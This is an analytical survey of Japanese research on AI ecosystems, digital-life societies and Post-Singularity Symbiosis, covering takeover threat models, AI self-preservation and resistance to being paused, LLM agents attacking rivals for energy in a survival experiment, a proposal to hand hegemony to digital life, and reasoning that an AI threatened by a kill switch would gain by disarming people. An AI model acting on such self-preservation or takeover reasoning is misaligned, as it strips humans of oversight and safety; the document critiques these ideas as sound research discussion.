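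Takahashi did allow that a lead gained by luck could become permanent, if the leading AI used the time before its rivals caught up to make its lead decisive. He called this a "frozen accident", a term borrowed from work on the history of life. The outcome depends on whether the leader can use its lead to widen the gap faster than its rivals close it. Suppose rivals close 10% of the gap every month. If the leader widens it by 5% a month, the gap shrinks by a net 5% a month and is down to about half after a year. If the leader widens it by 15% a month, the gap grows by 80% in a year.

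So the difficulty of prediction is not, on its own, a reliable reason to expect that no AI will dominate. The argument works reasonably well for rivals with similar resources that compete on reaction speed. A longer competition depends largely on whether a leading AI can improve itself faster than the others can catch up.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

In its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

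A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker condition than an AI redesigning itself. The two accounts may be compatible, but they differ on how much this help matters.

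OpenAI's data look more dramatic. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. He hoped AI companies could use it to set shared safety limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data covered 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast.

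Whether AI caused the change is much less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers solved some old problems and then applied computing power they had not been able to use well before. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but it is plausible and doesn't require self-improving AI.

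The measure has other problems:

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which most of the progress came from later stages of training. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.
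- Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.
- Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they make use of longer outputs.

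More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. More computing power didn't explain the speedup, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

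The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread they still add to. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore have come from adopting the same technique later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this account, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

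AI also seemed much better at assisting researchers than at replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments and achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

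This evidence suggests that the constraint on self-improvement was weakening in 2026 but still held. AI probably sped up some of the work, but how much is uncertain, and people still supplied many of the important ideas. Some of the gains came from better training, which falls under Takahashi's exception for poorly optimised designs, so slow physics experiments offer less protection than they might seem to.

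His assumption that leads fade looks better. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead for a while, and then Anthropic accelerated, caught up and took the lead. But these are large companies with comparable resources, and neither had an AI that could do its research unaided. If one of them built such an AI and kept it for internal use, that company would speed up while the invention spread more slowly. In the earlier example, it could go from widening the gap by 5% a month to widening it by 15%.

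### Control without an off switch

If no AI can dominate, Takahashi expects an ecosystem that people can't switch off either, mostly for economic reasons. An automated system is more useful the longer it can work without instructions, so businesses will keep buying more autonomy as long as the cost is reasonable. People come to depend on the AIs, and the AIs on each other. Anyone with access could still turn off a particular server, but turning off the whole ecosystem would be like turning off the internet or the power grid. Many separate purchases gradually make a shutdown too disruptive to carry out, even if no one decides to give up that option.

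Controlling a single AI involves finding out what it is trying to do and whether its developers can correct it. In an ecosystem, correcting one AI leaves the others running, and some of them may have relied on the behaviour that its developers removed. Takahashi also thought the ecosystem's behaviour could become unpredictable if either the individual AIs or the network of dependencies between them were complex enough. For example, one investor might sensibly limit losses with a trading AI that sells whenever prices drop by 5%. But if thousands of AIs follow the same rule, a small drop can set off a crash, even though each AI does what its owner wants.

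Even if only one AI in 10,000 behaves dangerously, a population of 10 million contains 1,000 dangerous ones. Making each AI safer reduces that number, but people would also need to know how quickly dangerous AIs can copy themselves and whether the other AIs would contain or join them. These questions are closer to epidemiology or financial regulation than to testing a product before its release.

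Takahashi's 2024 slides list the 2018 paper under "macro", or societal, alignment. They also include a project with Hayashi and Yamakawa to find out whether, and under what conditions, a system of humans, AIs and superintelligences has stable states. Yamakawa had meanwhile been working on the conditions for peace in a society of AIs, and later proposals called for AIs to monitor one another.

An ecosystem may be better for people than a singleton with bad goals, since no single AI can impose its will on everyone. But all of Takahashi's constraints concern what one AI can do to the others. They would not stop a large group of AIs from acting together to push humans aside, or from competing for land and energy until people had too little of either.

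## AI societies as keepers of the peace

Yamakawa was more hopeful about societies of AIs. In his 2019 paper *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, he argued that such a society could keep the peace among its own members and might then keep it among humans, who have never managed this on their own. Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) reprinted the paper in *Artificial Superintelligence*, a collection about coordination between AI developers.

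The argument starts from Yamakawa's 2017 warning that technology gives ever smaller groups the power to destroy everyone. Some scholars want governments to respond with mass surveillance. But Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, points out that the spread of such power also weakens governments' ability to enforce the law. Torres sees only one plausible way out, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. Yamakawa agreed that AI should help keep order, but he wanted to spread the job across many agents so that the system would survive if some failed.

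### Three conditions

Yamakawa thought an AI system could keep the peace among humans under three conditions:

1. The system runs continuously and stably.
2. It has a way of intervening that keeps the peace, based on a value or values that people share.
3. There is some minimum value that all human societies can accept.

He suggested the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a candidate for the shared value. In his picture, intelligent agents learn what each person or group values and provide them with benefits. They also persuade and educate people, and when people's interests conflict, they arbitrate using the values that all humanity shares. If two countries were arguing over a river, for example, some agents might look after the farmers on each bank while others worked out a fair division of the water.

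The paper investigates only the first condition. Yamakawa imagines that humans have sent agents to another planet to make it habitable. The agents all have this one goal, build new agents in factories, and get no help from Earth. He chose the setting to simplify the struggles of human society and to keep personal history from biasing the discussion. The agents have to spread out and act independently, because they must react quickly to local events and because an accident could destroy any one of them.

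He also assumes that the agents never lie, pretend or betray. This is a very large assumption, since one of the main worries in alignment research is an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The remaining question is whether honest agents with the same goal could still end up fighting.

### How honest agents come into conflict

Yamakawa thinks agents that share a common goal could still come into conflict. Each agent breaks the goal down into sub-goals that suit its body, task and surroundings, and these become what he calls local values. Suppose two agents are working to make a planet habitable. One has to melt ice for a lake, while the other needs the ground under its factory to stay frozen, so they will get in each other's way. Each also has a reason to protect its hardware, because it can't achieve its goals if it breaks. This is an example of instrumental convergence,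 the hypothesis that agents with different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

The agents can't simply compare plans and remove every clash. Communication links sometimes fail, and Yamakawa, like Takahashi, cites the CAP theorem on this point. Agents with different bodies and experience may also understand the same goal differently. Checking for conflicts takes a lot of computation too. If 1,000 agents have 10 sub-goals each, about 50 million pairs of sub-goals from different agents might clash, and ten times as many agents would produce about a hundred times as many pairs. A real system could skip pairs of agents that never meet, but it would have to check again whenever plans changed.

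Similar agents share goals more easily, so they tend to form groups. These groups then compete for resources, favour their own members and prepare to attack or defend, which takes effort away from the common goal.

Yamakawa's remedy is a distributed goal management system. When two agents clash, a third judges how much each one's sub-goal contributes to the common goal, and both must comply with the ruling. If an agent's sub-goals drift from the common goal and it can't correct them, another agent recalculates them. Agents also monitor each other, and in an emergency they can suspend a doubtful action or temporarily shut an agent down. The aim is for every agent to believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals", so that none needs to prepare for a fight.

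This list of functions is sensible, but Yamakawa gives no detailed procedure or simulation, and he acknowledges that many technical problems remain. Like the other agents, an arbiter can lose its connection, misunderstand one side or run out of time. He makes a reasonable case that honest agents could settle most of their disputes, but it doesn't cover a dishonest agent, which could report acceptable sub-goals while pursuing others.

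### From reproduction to war

The 2019 paper also considers why humans find peace hard. People can't come back from death, so they cling to life. They can reproduce only with their own species, and they often guess what others want from how they look. An agent's software, by contrast, is easy to store, copy and restart.

In *Life revolution scenario* (2023), Yamakawa and Matsuo turned this contrast into a general theory of conflict. Living things reproduce exponentially by making near-copies of themselves. A population that doubles every generation is about a thousand times larger after ten generations, so it soon runs short of food or space. Each individual looks after itself because it lacks the information and computing power to work out what would be best for everyone. Groups that use resources sparingly lose out to greedier ones, and many species evolve aggressive instincts. Animals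 also prefer their own kind, and unreliable communication makes them suspicious of others. These struggles did limited damage while technology was weak, but humans now have weapons that could destroy the biosphere.

In this theory, digital life forms are AIs that run on digital computers and can reproduce. To argue that they would avoid the same fate, Yamakawa and Matsuo use a "thinking process development diagram", a method from the study of failures and hazards. The left half starts with one big problem, that those who control powerful technology may destroy each other, and breaks it into smaller problems until they are concrete enough to solve. The right half combines the solutions step by step into an answer to the big problem. The diagram has 17 problems (K-1 to K-17), each with a matching solution (S-1 to S-17). The two halves meet at the seven most concrete problems, which *Sustainability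 of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) explains most clearly.

| Number | Problem for biological life | Proposed digital solution |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Bodies and brains come only from self-replication | Factories can build hardware to any design |
| 12 | Evolution tests designs only on living individuals, close to existing ones | Simulations can test very different designs |
| 13 | Only members of the same species share design data | The whole society shares it |
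| 14 | Unreliable communication causes suspicion | Digital communication is more reliable |
| 15 | Brains have limited computing power | Computers are faster and have more capacity |
| 16 | Intelligent individuals try to stay active all the time | Individuals can lie dormant until needed |
| 17 | Life stores genetic information by making many copies of whole organisms | Digital storage is cheap |

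The last two rows show how the diagram works. Life depends on keeping huge numbers of individuals active (K-10), because dead animals can't be restarted and genetic information survives only through reproduction. This uses up resources (K-5), which makes competition worse (K-3) and threatens everyone (K-1). A digital society could keep its information in storage and most of its members dormant (S-10), so it would need far fewer resources (S-5). It would launch individuals when there was work for them (S-3), which would help keep it stable (S-1). A few groups would stay active to manage goals, look after the stored individuals and continue scientific work. Better communication and computing would also make it possible to base goal management on what is best for the whole society.

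The diagram is useful because a reader can check that every listed problem has a proposed solution. But the list comes from biological life, so it leaves out problems that digital life might have. For example, a computer virus could spread through millions of agents in minutes, or every copy of a program could have the same flaw. The diagram also doesn't show whether a solution is strong enough. Yamakawa acknowledges that reliable communication may not always be enough to create trust.

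### Cheap copies, scarce chips

The best part of the argument is its point about dormancy. A paused program can be restarted, unlike a soldier who dies for his country. If the program trusts the other AIs to pursue the same goals while it is paused, it has much less reason to resist being switched off. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligent agents must always fight to stay active.

Without that trust, the answer is much weaker. In 2019 Yamakawa wrote that the society need not restart an agent that the others had forgotten and that could no longer serve them. If someone restarted it by mistake, the others would shut it down immediately. An agent that cared about its local values might therefore try to avoid being paused.

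Storing a copy of a program takes few resources, but running one takes chips and electricity. If a program doubled every hour, a single copy would become more than a million in 20 hours, provided there were enough machines. Human populations take decades to double once. Copying therefore allows much faster exponential growth, and an AI society is peaceful only if its members don't grow that way. Yamakawa and Matsuo assume that individuals start running only when society needs them, but someone has to enforce that rule, since being digital doesn't guarantee it.

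Yamakawa and Matsuo's own explanation of why thrift fails in nature is a serious problem for their proposed society. Suppose 99% of active agents belong to groups that grow by 1% a month, and the other 1% belong to a group that grows by 10% a month. The fast-growing group will be the majority in about four and a half years. The goal management system would have to stop it while it was small, and keep stopping others like it for as long as the society lasted. Yamakawa and Matsuo in effect give the system this job by having it monitor everyone's goals, but they don't show that it could do it. A reader commenting on *Sustainability of digital life form societies*, the LessWrong version of the 2024 paper, raised a related worry that harsh economic competition might lead digital beings to sacrifice their own values for efficiency.

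Two parts of the diagram also conflict. Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that whoever controls powerful technology has to be the most intelligent, so digital life should keep improving its hardware, but they also want it to use as few resources as possible. Better designs can reduce the resources intelligence requires, but an AI with more chips and energy will usually be able to do more. A single digital society might agree on a limit, but two rival ones would each have a reason to exceed it, much like countries in an arms race.

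Peace among the AIs then depends on a shared goal. Yamakawa and Matsuo doubt that AIs would keep a goal of serving humans, because instrumental convergence would gradually draw them towards survival. They therefore propose "survival of information" as the goal of all life, partly because they see no other promising candidate. This is a clever way to deal with drifting goals. But instrumental convergence gives each agent a reason to preserve itself, not everyone's information, so two agents that both want to survive can still fight over a limited supply of electricity.

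Yamakawa seems aware of the physical limits. In another 2024 paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, he lists 21 technologies that AIs would need to survive without people, including self-repair, energy supply and hardware replication, which currently requires chip factories. He asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be. Four of the five runs suggested that AIs on their own would need several decades to more than a century for most of the list. The fifth run reversed the order and rated AIs alone in space as the easiest case, even though it used the same model as the fourth, Gemini. Yamakawa rightly warns against trusting these ratings too much.

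The same paper accepts that AIs competing for the same resources may pursue self-preservation to counter their rivals. It also says people could use their physical help as leverage for as long as AIs need it. However, deliberately delaying AIs' independence could turn them against people if they want to survive.

### What language models did when energy ran out

Experiments provide some evidence of how digital agents behave under scarcity. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, reproducing used 150, and agents died when they ran out of energy. The instructions listed the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive or reproduce. With plenty of energy, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and their population grew exponentially over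 200 steps.

In another test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. An added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model.

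The experiment doesn't refute Yamakawa, because these agents died permanently and had no arbiter. In his society, both could have gone dormant until more energy arrived. The instructions also told agents that they could attack and kill others for their energy, which may have prompted them to do so. Still, being digital didn't stop some of them from multiplying or fighting, so peace in a digital society would have to come from its rules and the character of its members.

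In the same study, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, compared with every trial when the path was safe, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always obeyed. This matters for the goal management system because whether an agent puts a common goal ahead of its own survival depends on the model behind it.

### Who decides what peace requires?

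Even a perfectly stable AI society would meet only the first of Yamakawa's conditions. The other two are political, and he leaves them mostly unresolved.

People can share the Sustainable Development Goals and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a dam would bring clean electricity to two million people but flood the homes of 20,000. Clean energy and secure housing are both widely accepted aims, and the goals don't include a rule for weighing one against the other. Whoever chooses the weights is governing, even if everyone agreed to the goals. Yamakawa noted that human operators might help to run the system at first, and that preventing them from influencing it arbitrarily would be a new problem, but he offered no solution. Those operators could become the kind of small group with enormous power that he was worried about.

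Using many agents instead of a supersingleton gives little protection to someone who rejects the agents' common goal, because the agents follow each other's rulings and so act as a single authority. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), Inoue follows Aristotle in classifying AI futures by who rules and for whose benefit. Inoue considers an interdependent society of AIs and humans the most promising, partly because AIs would have a selfish reason to keep it stable. Such a society could still become a kind of mob rule if its members chased short-term gains, exhausted shared resources or passed on each other's errors. Stability may also benefit the AIs without benefiting people, especially once the AIs no longer need them.

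Yamakawa also doesn't explain how anyone could refuse an intervention. In the agents' own society, both sides have to accept an arbiter's ruling, and the other agents can temporarily shut down a dangerous one. For humans, he mentions arbitration, persuasion and education, but not what happens to people who remain unpersuaded. The human equivalent of a shutdown would presumably be detention. He doesn't describe any way for people to appeal or to dismiss the arbiters.

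Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why this would be hard to fix. Democracies already delegate power to experts such as central bankers, but elected politicians can judge their performance and take the power back. People might be unable to do either with a superintelligence. Rost tests this kind of rule against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Careful design might fix two of them, by limiting what the AI may decide and making the arrangement robust under stress. The other two are harder:

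- People should be able to follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, but they might not understand a superintelligence's reasons.
- People should be able to contest and control whoever has power over them. If they can't, even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates them, because its good behaviour is its own choice.

Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows best therefore has the right to give orders. Yamakawa's argument is vulnerable to this objection because his reasons for thinking that AIs might be better at keeping the peace don't establish that they have the right to impose it. A defender could reply that extinction would be worse than losing some control. That might justify giving AIs a narrow power to stop someone from releasing a deadly virus, but it is a much weaker argument for letting them arbitrate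 human conflicts in general.

Voting would not easily restore control either. Yamakawa pointed out that counting votes makes no sense among agents that can copy themselves, so an AI society should choose whichever plan best serves the common goal. He thought equal votes were still appropriate for humans, but didn't explain what would happen when the human vote conflicted with the AIs' preferred plan.

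### Handing over power

Yamakawa and Matsuo went much further in 2023, proposing a "life revolution" in which humanity voluntarily gives up its position as the species in control of technology and hegemony passes, in the words of the paper's subtitle, to "a digital life form society to make life eternal". They presented this as possibly the next best option if humans can't stop wasting resources, fighting or losing ground to AI. They wanted people to raise digital life with parental love.

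Yamakawa and Matsuo expect people to have less and less to offer digital life. At first, the two would help each other, because each could do things the other couldn't. Once computers could fully reproduce human intelligence and robots had surpassed the human body, only humans would benefit from the relationship. They compare people's position then to that of animals and plants today. They admit there is no guarantee that the digital society would keep any friendly values it started with.

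To make the change easier to accept, Yamakawa and Matsuo describe three stages, borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark. In the first, property rights protect humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and digital life. In the second, a "protector god" looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the third, digital descendants replace humanity. By Rost's standard, the second stage may be the worst for human freedom, because people can hardly contest a ruler they don't know about. Yamakawa and Matsuo seem to treat public acceptance mainly as a way to get cooperation. They don't say who could consent on humanity's behalf, or what would happen to a country that refused.

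People would have some representation through "digital sapiences", AIs that carry on human culture and ways of thinking and can keep up with the rest of digital society. Some would be uploads of particular people. However, they would last only as long as they were useful to the digital society, so they would be poorly placed to defend anyone else. Yamakawa and Matsuo acknowledge that digital sapiences might not be ready in time, and that they have no method for keeping them useful. They also understand that people may feel uncomfortable if the only trace of humanity left is a pattern in a computer.

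The reader on LessWrong suggested that humans keep more of the power. Several teams with AI tools would form a democratically run "Guardian Council" and monitor the world's data centres and each other. Many people would object to the scale of surveillance this would require, but voters could at least replace the council.

Yamakawa and Matsuo withdrew their paper from the journal they had submitted it to. For a 2024 robotics ethics conference, Yamakawa reworked only the first half and left out the plan for handing over power. He presented a peaceful digital society as a possible foundation for sustaining human society. But he still thought such a society would be too large and complicated for humans to manage, so people would depend on it without being able to control it.

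## Living with a superintelligence that cannot be controlled

*Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) then proposed a research field that takes the loss of control as its starting point. Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS) is the study of how people could survive and keep their values in a world where a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence. The "singularity" is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict.

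Yamakawa described PSS as a last bastion that people might never need. Superintelligence could take more than a century to arrive, humanity could decide to halt its development, or someone could find a way to control it. But AI was advancing quickly and the other options looked difficult, so he thought it prudent to prepare.

### Three premises

PSS rests on three premises:

1. A superintelligence beyond human control is likely to arrive, because the technology is improving and its development is hard to halt.
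2. A superintelligence that survives will want to preserve itself, both as software and as the hardware that runs it.
3. Within those limits, people should keep their present values as far as they can while they adapt.

Yamakawa bases the premise about self-preservation on instrumental convergence, but his wording also suggests a simpler argument. AIs that don't maintain themselves will tend to disappear, so those that remain will probably be good at surviving. This argument holds even if most AIs don't care whether they survive.

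Hayashi and Takahashi have since added a mathematical argument. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025), they proved that the most intelligent agent theoretically possible maximises its "empowerment", roughly the range of actions open to it. Hayashi concluded that such an agent would eventually depart from human instructions and pursue its own aims. However, the theorem describes an idealised agent that no real computer could run, so it only suggests how actual AIs might behave.

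The premise about human values is a choice rather than a prediction, and it concedes a lot. If a superintelligence tolerated human art and family life but not elections, people would still meet PSS's requirement to keep their values "as far as possible". Yamakawa doesn't rank the values, so it is unclear which ones people should defend longest.

### From human usefulness to human settlements in space

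Yamakawa divides the field into three areas: analysing superintelligence, guiding it, and strengthening humans.

The analysis area includes the question of what value people would have to a superintelligence. Yamakawa's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that started by learning from records of human games. A society of AIs might likewise consult human culture when it develops its own ethics, or use human labour. He also suggests estimating when people would stop being necessary. The AlphaGo example is worrying because its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and played better.

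The guidance area includes managing the takeoff, the period before a superintelligence becomes stable and independent. During the takeoff, people would try to prevent critical failures and keep the superintelligence's goals from drifting. Yamakawa acknowledges that nobody yet knows which strategies would work.

To strengthen humans, Yamakawa suggests spreading into space so that one disaster can't kill everyone. He admits this would be hard to do soon and might not help against a superintelligence that was trying to harm people. It would offer more protection against an accident, or against an AI that didn't care about humans and only wanted the Earth's resources. Strengthening humans, in his view, also includes finding purpose without traditional work and building decentralised societies that don't depend on a single AI. He also drafted ten principles for human survival, several of which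 explain what people should do "even under the control of AI".

Another theme in the guidance area seems to work against human safety. Yamakawa wants to prepare for a rapid increase in intelligence once superintelligence exists, partly because an extraterrestrial intelligence might be a threat, though none has been detected. He therefore proposes investing early in basic physics, such as materials research, which could otherwise hold progress back. But slow physics experiments were one of Takahashi's reasons for doubting that an AI could improve its own hardware quickly, so Yamakawa's proposal would remove a possible limit on a superintelligence that people can't control.

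### Holding threats in reserve

The proposal's most uncomfortable idea is that people might let a superintelligence know they could attack it. Yamakawa mentions a switch that would trigger a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics, as well as simulated attacks and deceiving the superintelligence into thinking that humanity has various kill switches. The stated purpose is to make the superintelligence more robust against aggression, which is rather confusing, since people would be threatening it while helping it withstand the threat. Yamakawa warns that these measures could destroy the trust between humanity and superintelligence.

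He is right to worry. The bluff is weak because he suggested it on a public forum, where a superintelligence could read about it. A real switch might be worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone triggers it by accident or during a war, even though the AI has behaved well. The AI's chance of lasting a century is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If disarming people carried a one-off 20% risk of triggering the switch, an AI that wanted to survive would be better off disarming them immediately. The threat could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, unless the people holding the switch were extremely reliable. Yamakawa's own warnings about how many people can now do catastrophic damage give little reason to expect such reliability. A worldwide pulse would also cut off the electricity that hospitals and water systems need.

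Later versions of PSS put more emphasis on good relations. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) added the well-being of AI to the field's aims. In a comment under the original proposal, Okamoto called rights for AIs an important part of symbiosis. A threat of destruction is even harder to fit into this version.

### The workshop in Philadelphia

PSS reached an international audience on 3 March 2025, through a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* (Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 accepted papers, on subjects from consciousness to brain–machine interfaces. Taichiro Endo won the best paper award for a proposal to support an AI's development through experience until it and humans could benefit each other.

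The main speakers didn't all share Yamakawa's approach. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, argued that superintelligence is by nature opaque, unpredictable and hard to control. Mark S. Miller of the software company Agoric wanted to spread power across decentralised systems. He also proposed something like universal basic capital, so that people could survive once their skills lost their economic value. Evan Miyazono, who runs the nonprofit Atlas Computing, took an approach closer to keeping control than to living without it. He argued that rules make AI safer than values do, and wanted precise safety specifications that software could check automatically.

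### Benevolent convergence

If people can't control a superintelligence, they need some other reason to expect good treatment. In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, Yamakawa (2024) suggested two ways a superintelligence might come to care about all sentient beings, whether or not they were useful to it. It might become altruistic to survive within a society, or it might arrive at altruism by exploring values on its own. He acknowledged Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but still considered altruism a realistic prospect.

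At the AAAI workshop, Yamakawa presented a related idea, the benevolent convergence hypothesis. According to *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025), advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. Alon and colleagues' workshop report gives a stronger version, in which AI systems will eventually behave peacefully. The LessWrong version of the proposal, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy Based on the NAIA Vision*, is more cautious. It applies the hypothesis only to "some advanced AI", calls it unproven and leaves the necessary conditions for later research.

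Benevolent convergence, in which AIs come to care about people for their own sake, is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, in which AIs come to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI that needs people to repair its servers has an instrumental reason to treat them well, but it loses that reason once robots can do the repairs. Inoue's argument for cooperation relies on this kind of mutual dependence, so it doesn't require benevolence, but it holds only while the dependence lasts.

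Yamakawa expects it to fade. The LessWrong post therefore describes a dangerous transition in which AIs need people less and less but may not yet care about them. It illustrates this with a "Human Preservation Index", which tracks how likely an AI is to preserve humanity for ethical or self-interested reasons. The post gives no data, but invented numbers can show the idea. The last column assumes that either reason alone is enough and that the two are independent.

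| Stage | AI has a selfish reason to preserve people | AI has an ethical reason | AI has at least one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dependence | 99% | 10% | 99% |
| Transition | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Independence, with benevolent convergence | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Independence, without it | 0% | 10% | 10% |

On these numbers, getting through the transition does not solve the whole problem, because what happens once AIs are independent depends almost entirely on whether the hypothesis is true.

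The main argument for adopting the hypothesis of benevolent convergence is weak. In the 2025 paper, Yamakawa reasons that if such convergence were impossible, human efforts would be futile. At best this is a reason to act as if the hypothesis might be true, not evidence that it is. The argument also overlooks other useful things people could do, such as deliberately giving an AI good values, keeping it under control, or not building it. Human efforts would be futile only if all of these had already failed.

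Neither of the two routes to altruism ensures that humans would be safe. An AI may learn to cooperate with other AIs because they can harm or help it, but not with people, who would have much less power. An AI that thinks carefully about values may not become benevolent, or may understand why benevolence is good without caring about it. Even a benevolent AI might not protect humans. If it valued all minds equally and could run a billion happy digital minds on the land that feeds a city, it might decide to sacrifice the city.

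### An alliance that AIs would want to join

Yamakawa proposes the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA) for the transition, an organisation that would be a stable point of contact between humanity and advanced AIs. AIs would have to find it more trustworthy than any other human organisation, so that they would gain more by supporting it than by turning against people. A council would run it, with selected AIs as special advisers.

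The alliance would combine four kinds of work: helping AIs develop their own ethics, aligning them with human values, monitoring and controlling them, and preventing wars between people. The LessWrong post proposes balancing these, since very strict controls could give an AI a reason to escape them, while very loose ones could let dangerous AIs spread. Some limits, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would therefore be fixed, while AIs' higher-level ethics could develop more freely.

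NAIA would have two main tools. One is a staged system that gives an AI more or fewer permissions according to ongoing audits. The other is a framework for estimating the risk that AIs will "betray" humanity, the post's metaphor for a rational decision to stop cooperating. Wars raise this risk because they threaten the computers that AIs depend on. Yamakawa hopes that leaders who understand this will be more reluctant to fight, though he expects prevention to depend mainly on ordinary diplomacy.

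The staged permissions are sensible and don't depend on benevolent convergence. The effect on war is more doubtful, because a government that is losing may care more about immediate defeat than about how AIs will react later. Nobody has worked out how to measure the risk of betrayal, so leaders would have little basis for judging it. The post describes NAIA as mainly a concept and winning international trust as a major challenge. The plan is to attract technology companies by offering them a foothold in countries that recognise the scheme, but those countries would have to join first.

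### The manifesto

Yamakawa turned these ideas into a public campaign on 13 June 2025, when he launched the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto at Interop Tokyo, a technology trade show. In its single sentence, he states his belief that people's best hope of a lasting future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to "live in symbiosis and flourish together", looking after one another's welfare and preventing catastrophes.

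The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), lists nine early signatories. They include Yampolskiy, Miller and Miyazono from the AAAI workshop, the neural-network pioneer Shunichi Amari, the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi, a manga artist and a science fiction writer. Yamakawa (2025) writes in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that more than 170 people had signed by the first public dialogue on 15 July, and he hoped to reach thousands. When ALIGN opened its symbiosis chapter in January 2026, Yamakawa mentioned the signature campaign in his greeting but gave no new total.

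The announcement proposed five lines of activity, one of which was to suppress human conflicts that harm the most advanced AIs. A month later Yamakawa presented four pillars instead, as the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) records:

- emergent machine ethics, in which AIs form ethical norms that favour humanity
- an AI immune system, in which AIs monitor and contain dangerous AIs
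- a mutual benefit treaty, under which humans and AIs would defend each other
- resilient human organisations, decentralised groups that AIs trust and that help to lead the transition

In the last pillar, governance moves from human leadership to collaboration and then to leadership by AIs. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement's call for "equal coexistence", because a country where one group makes the decisions isn't usually equal, even if the other group is treated well.

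### Why people hadn't signed

Yamakawa held the first dialogue for people who were interested in the manifesto but reluctant to sign it. He spoke alongside Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on shogi programs, and a commentator on AI risk who writes as bioshok. They identified four barriers:

- People who expect AI to overtake humans very quickly consider symbiosis unrealistic and worry more about AI taking over.
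- In cultures that place humans above everything else, an equal relationship with AI can be hard to accept.
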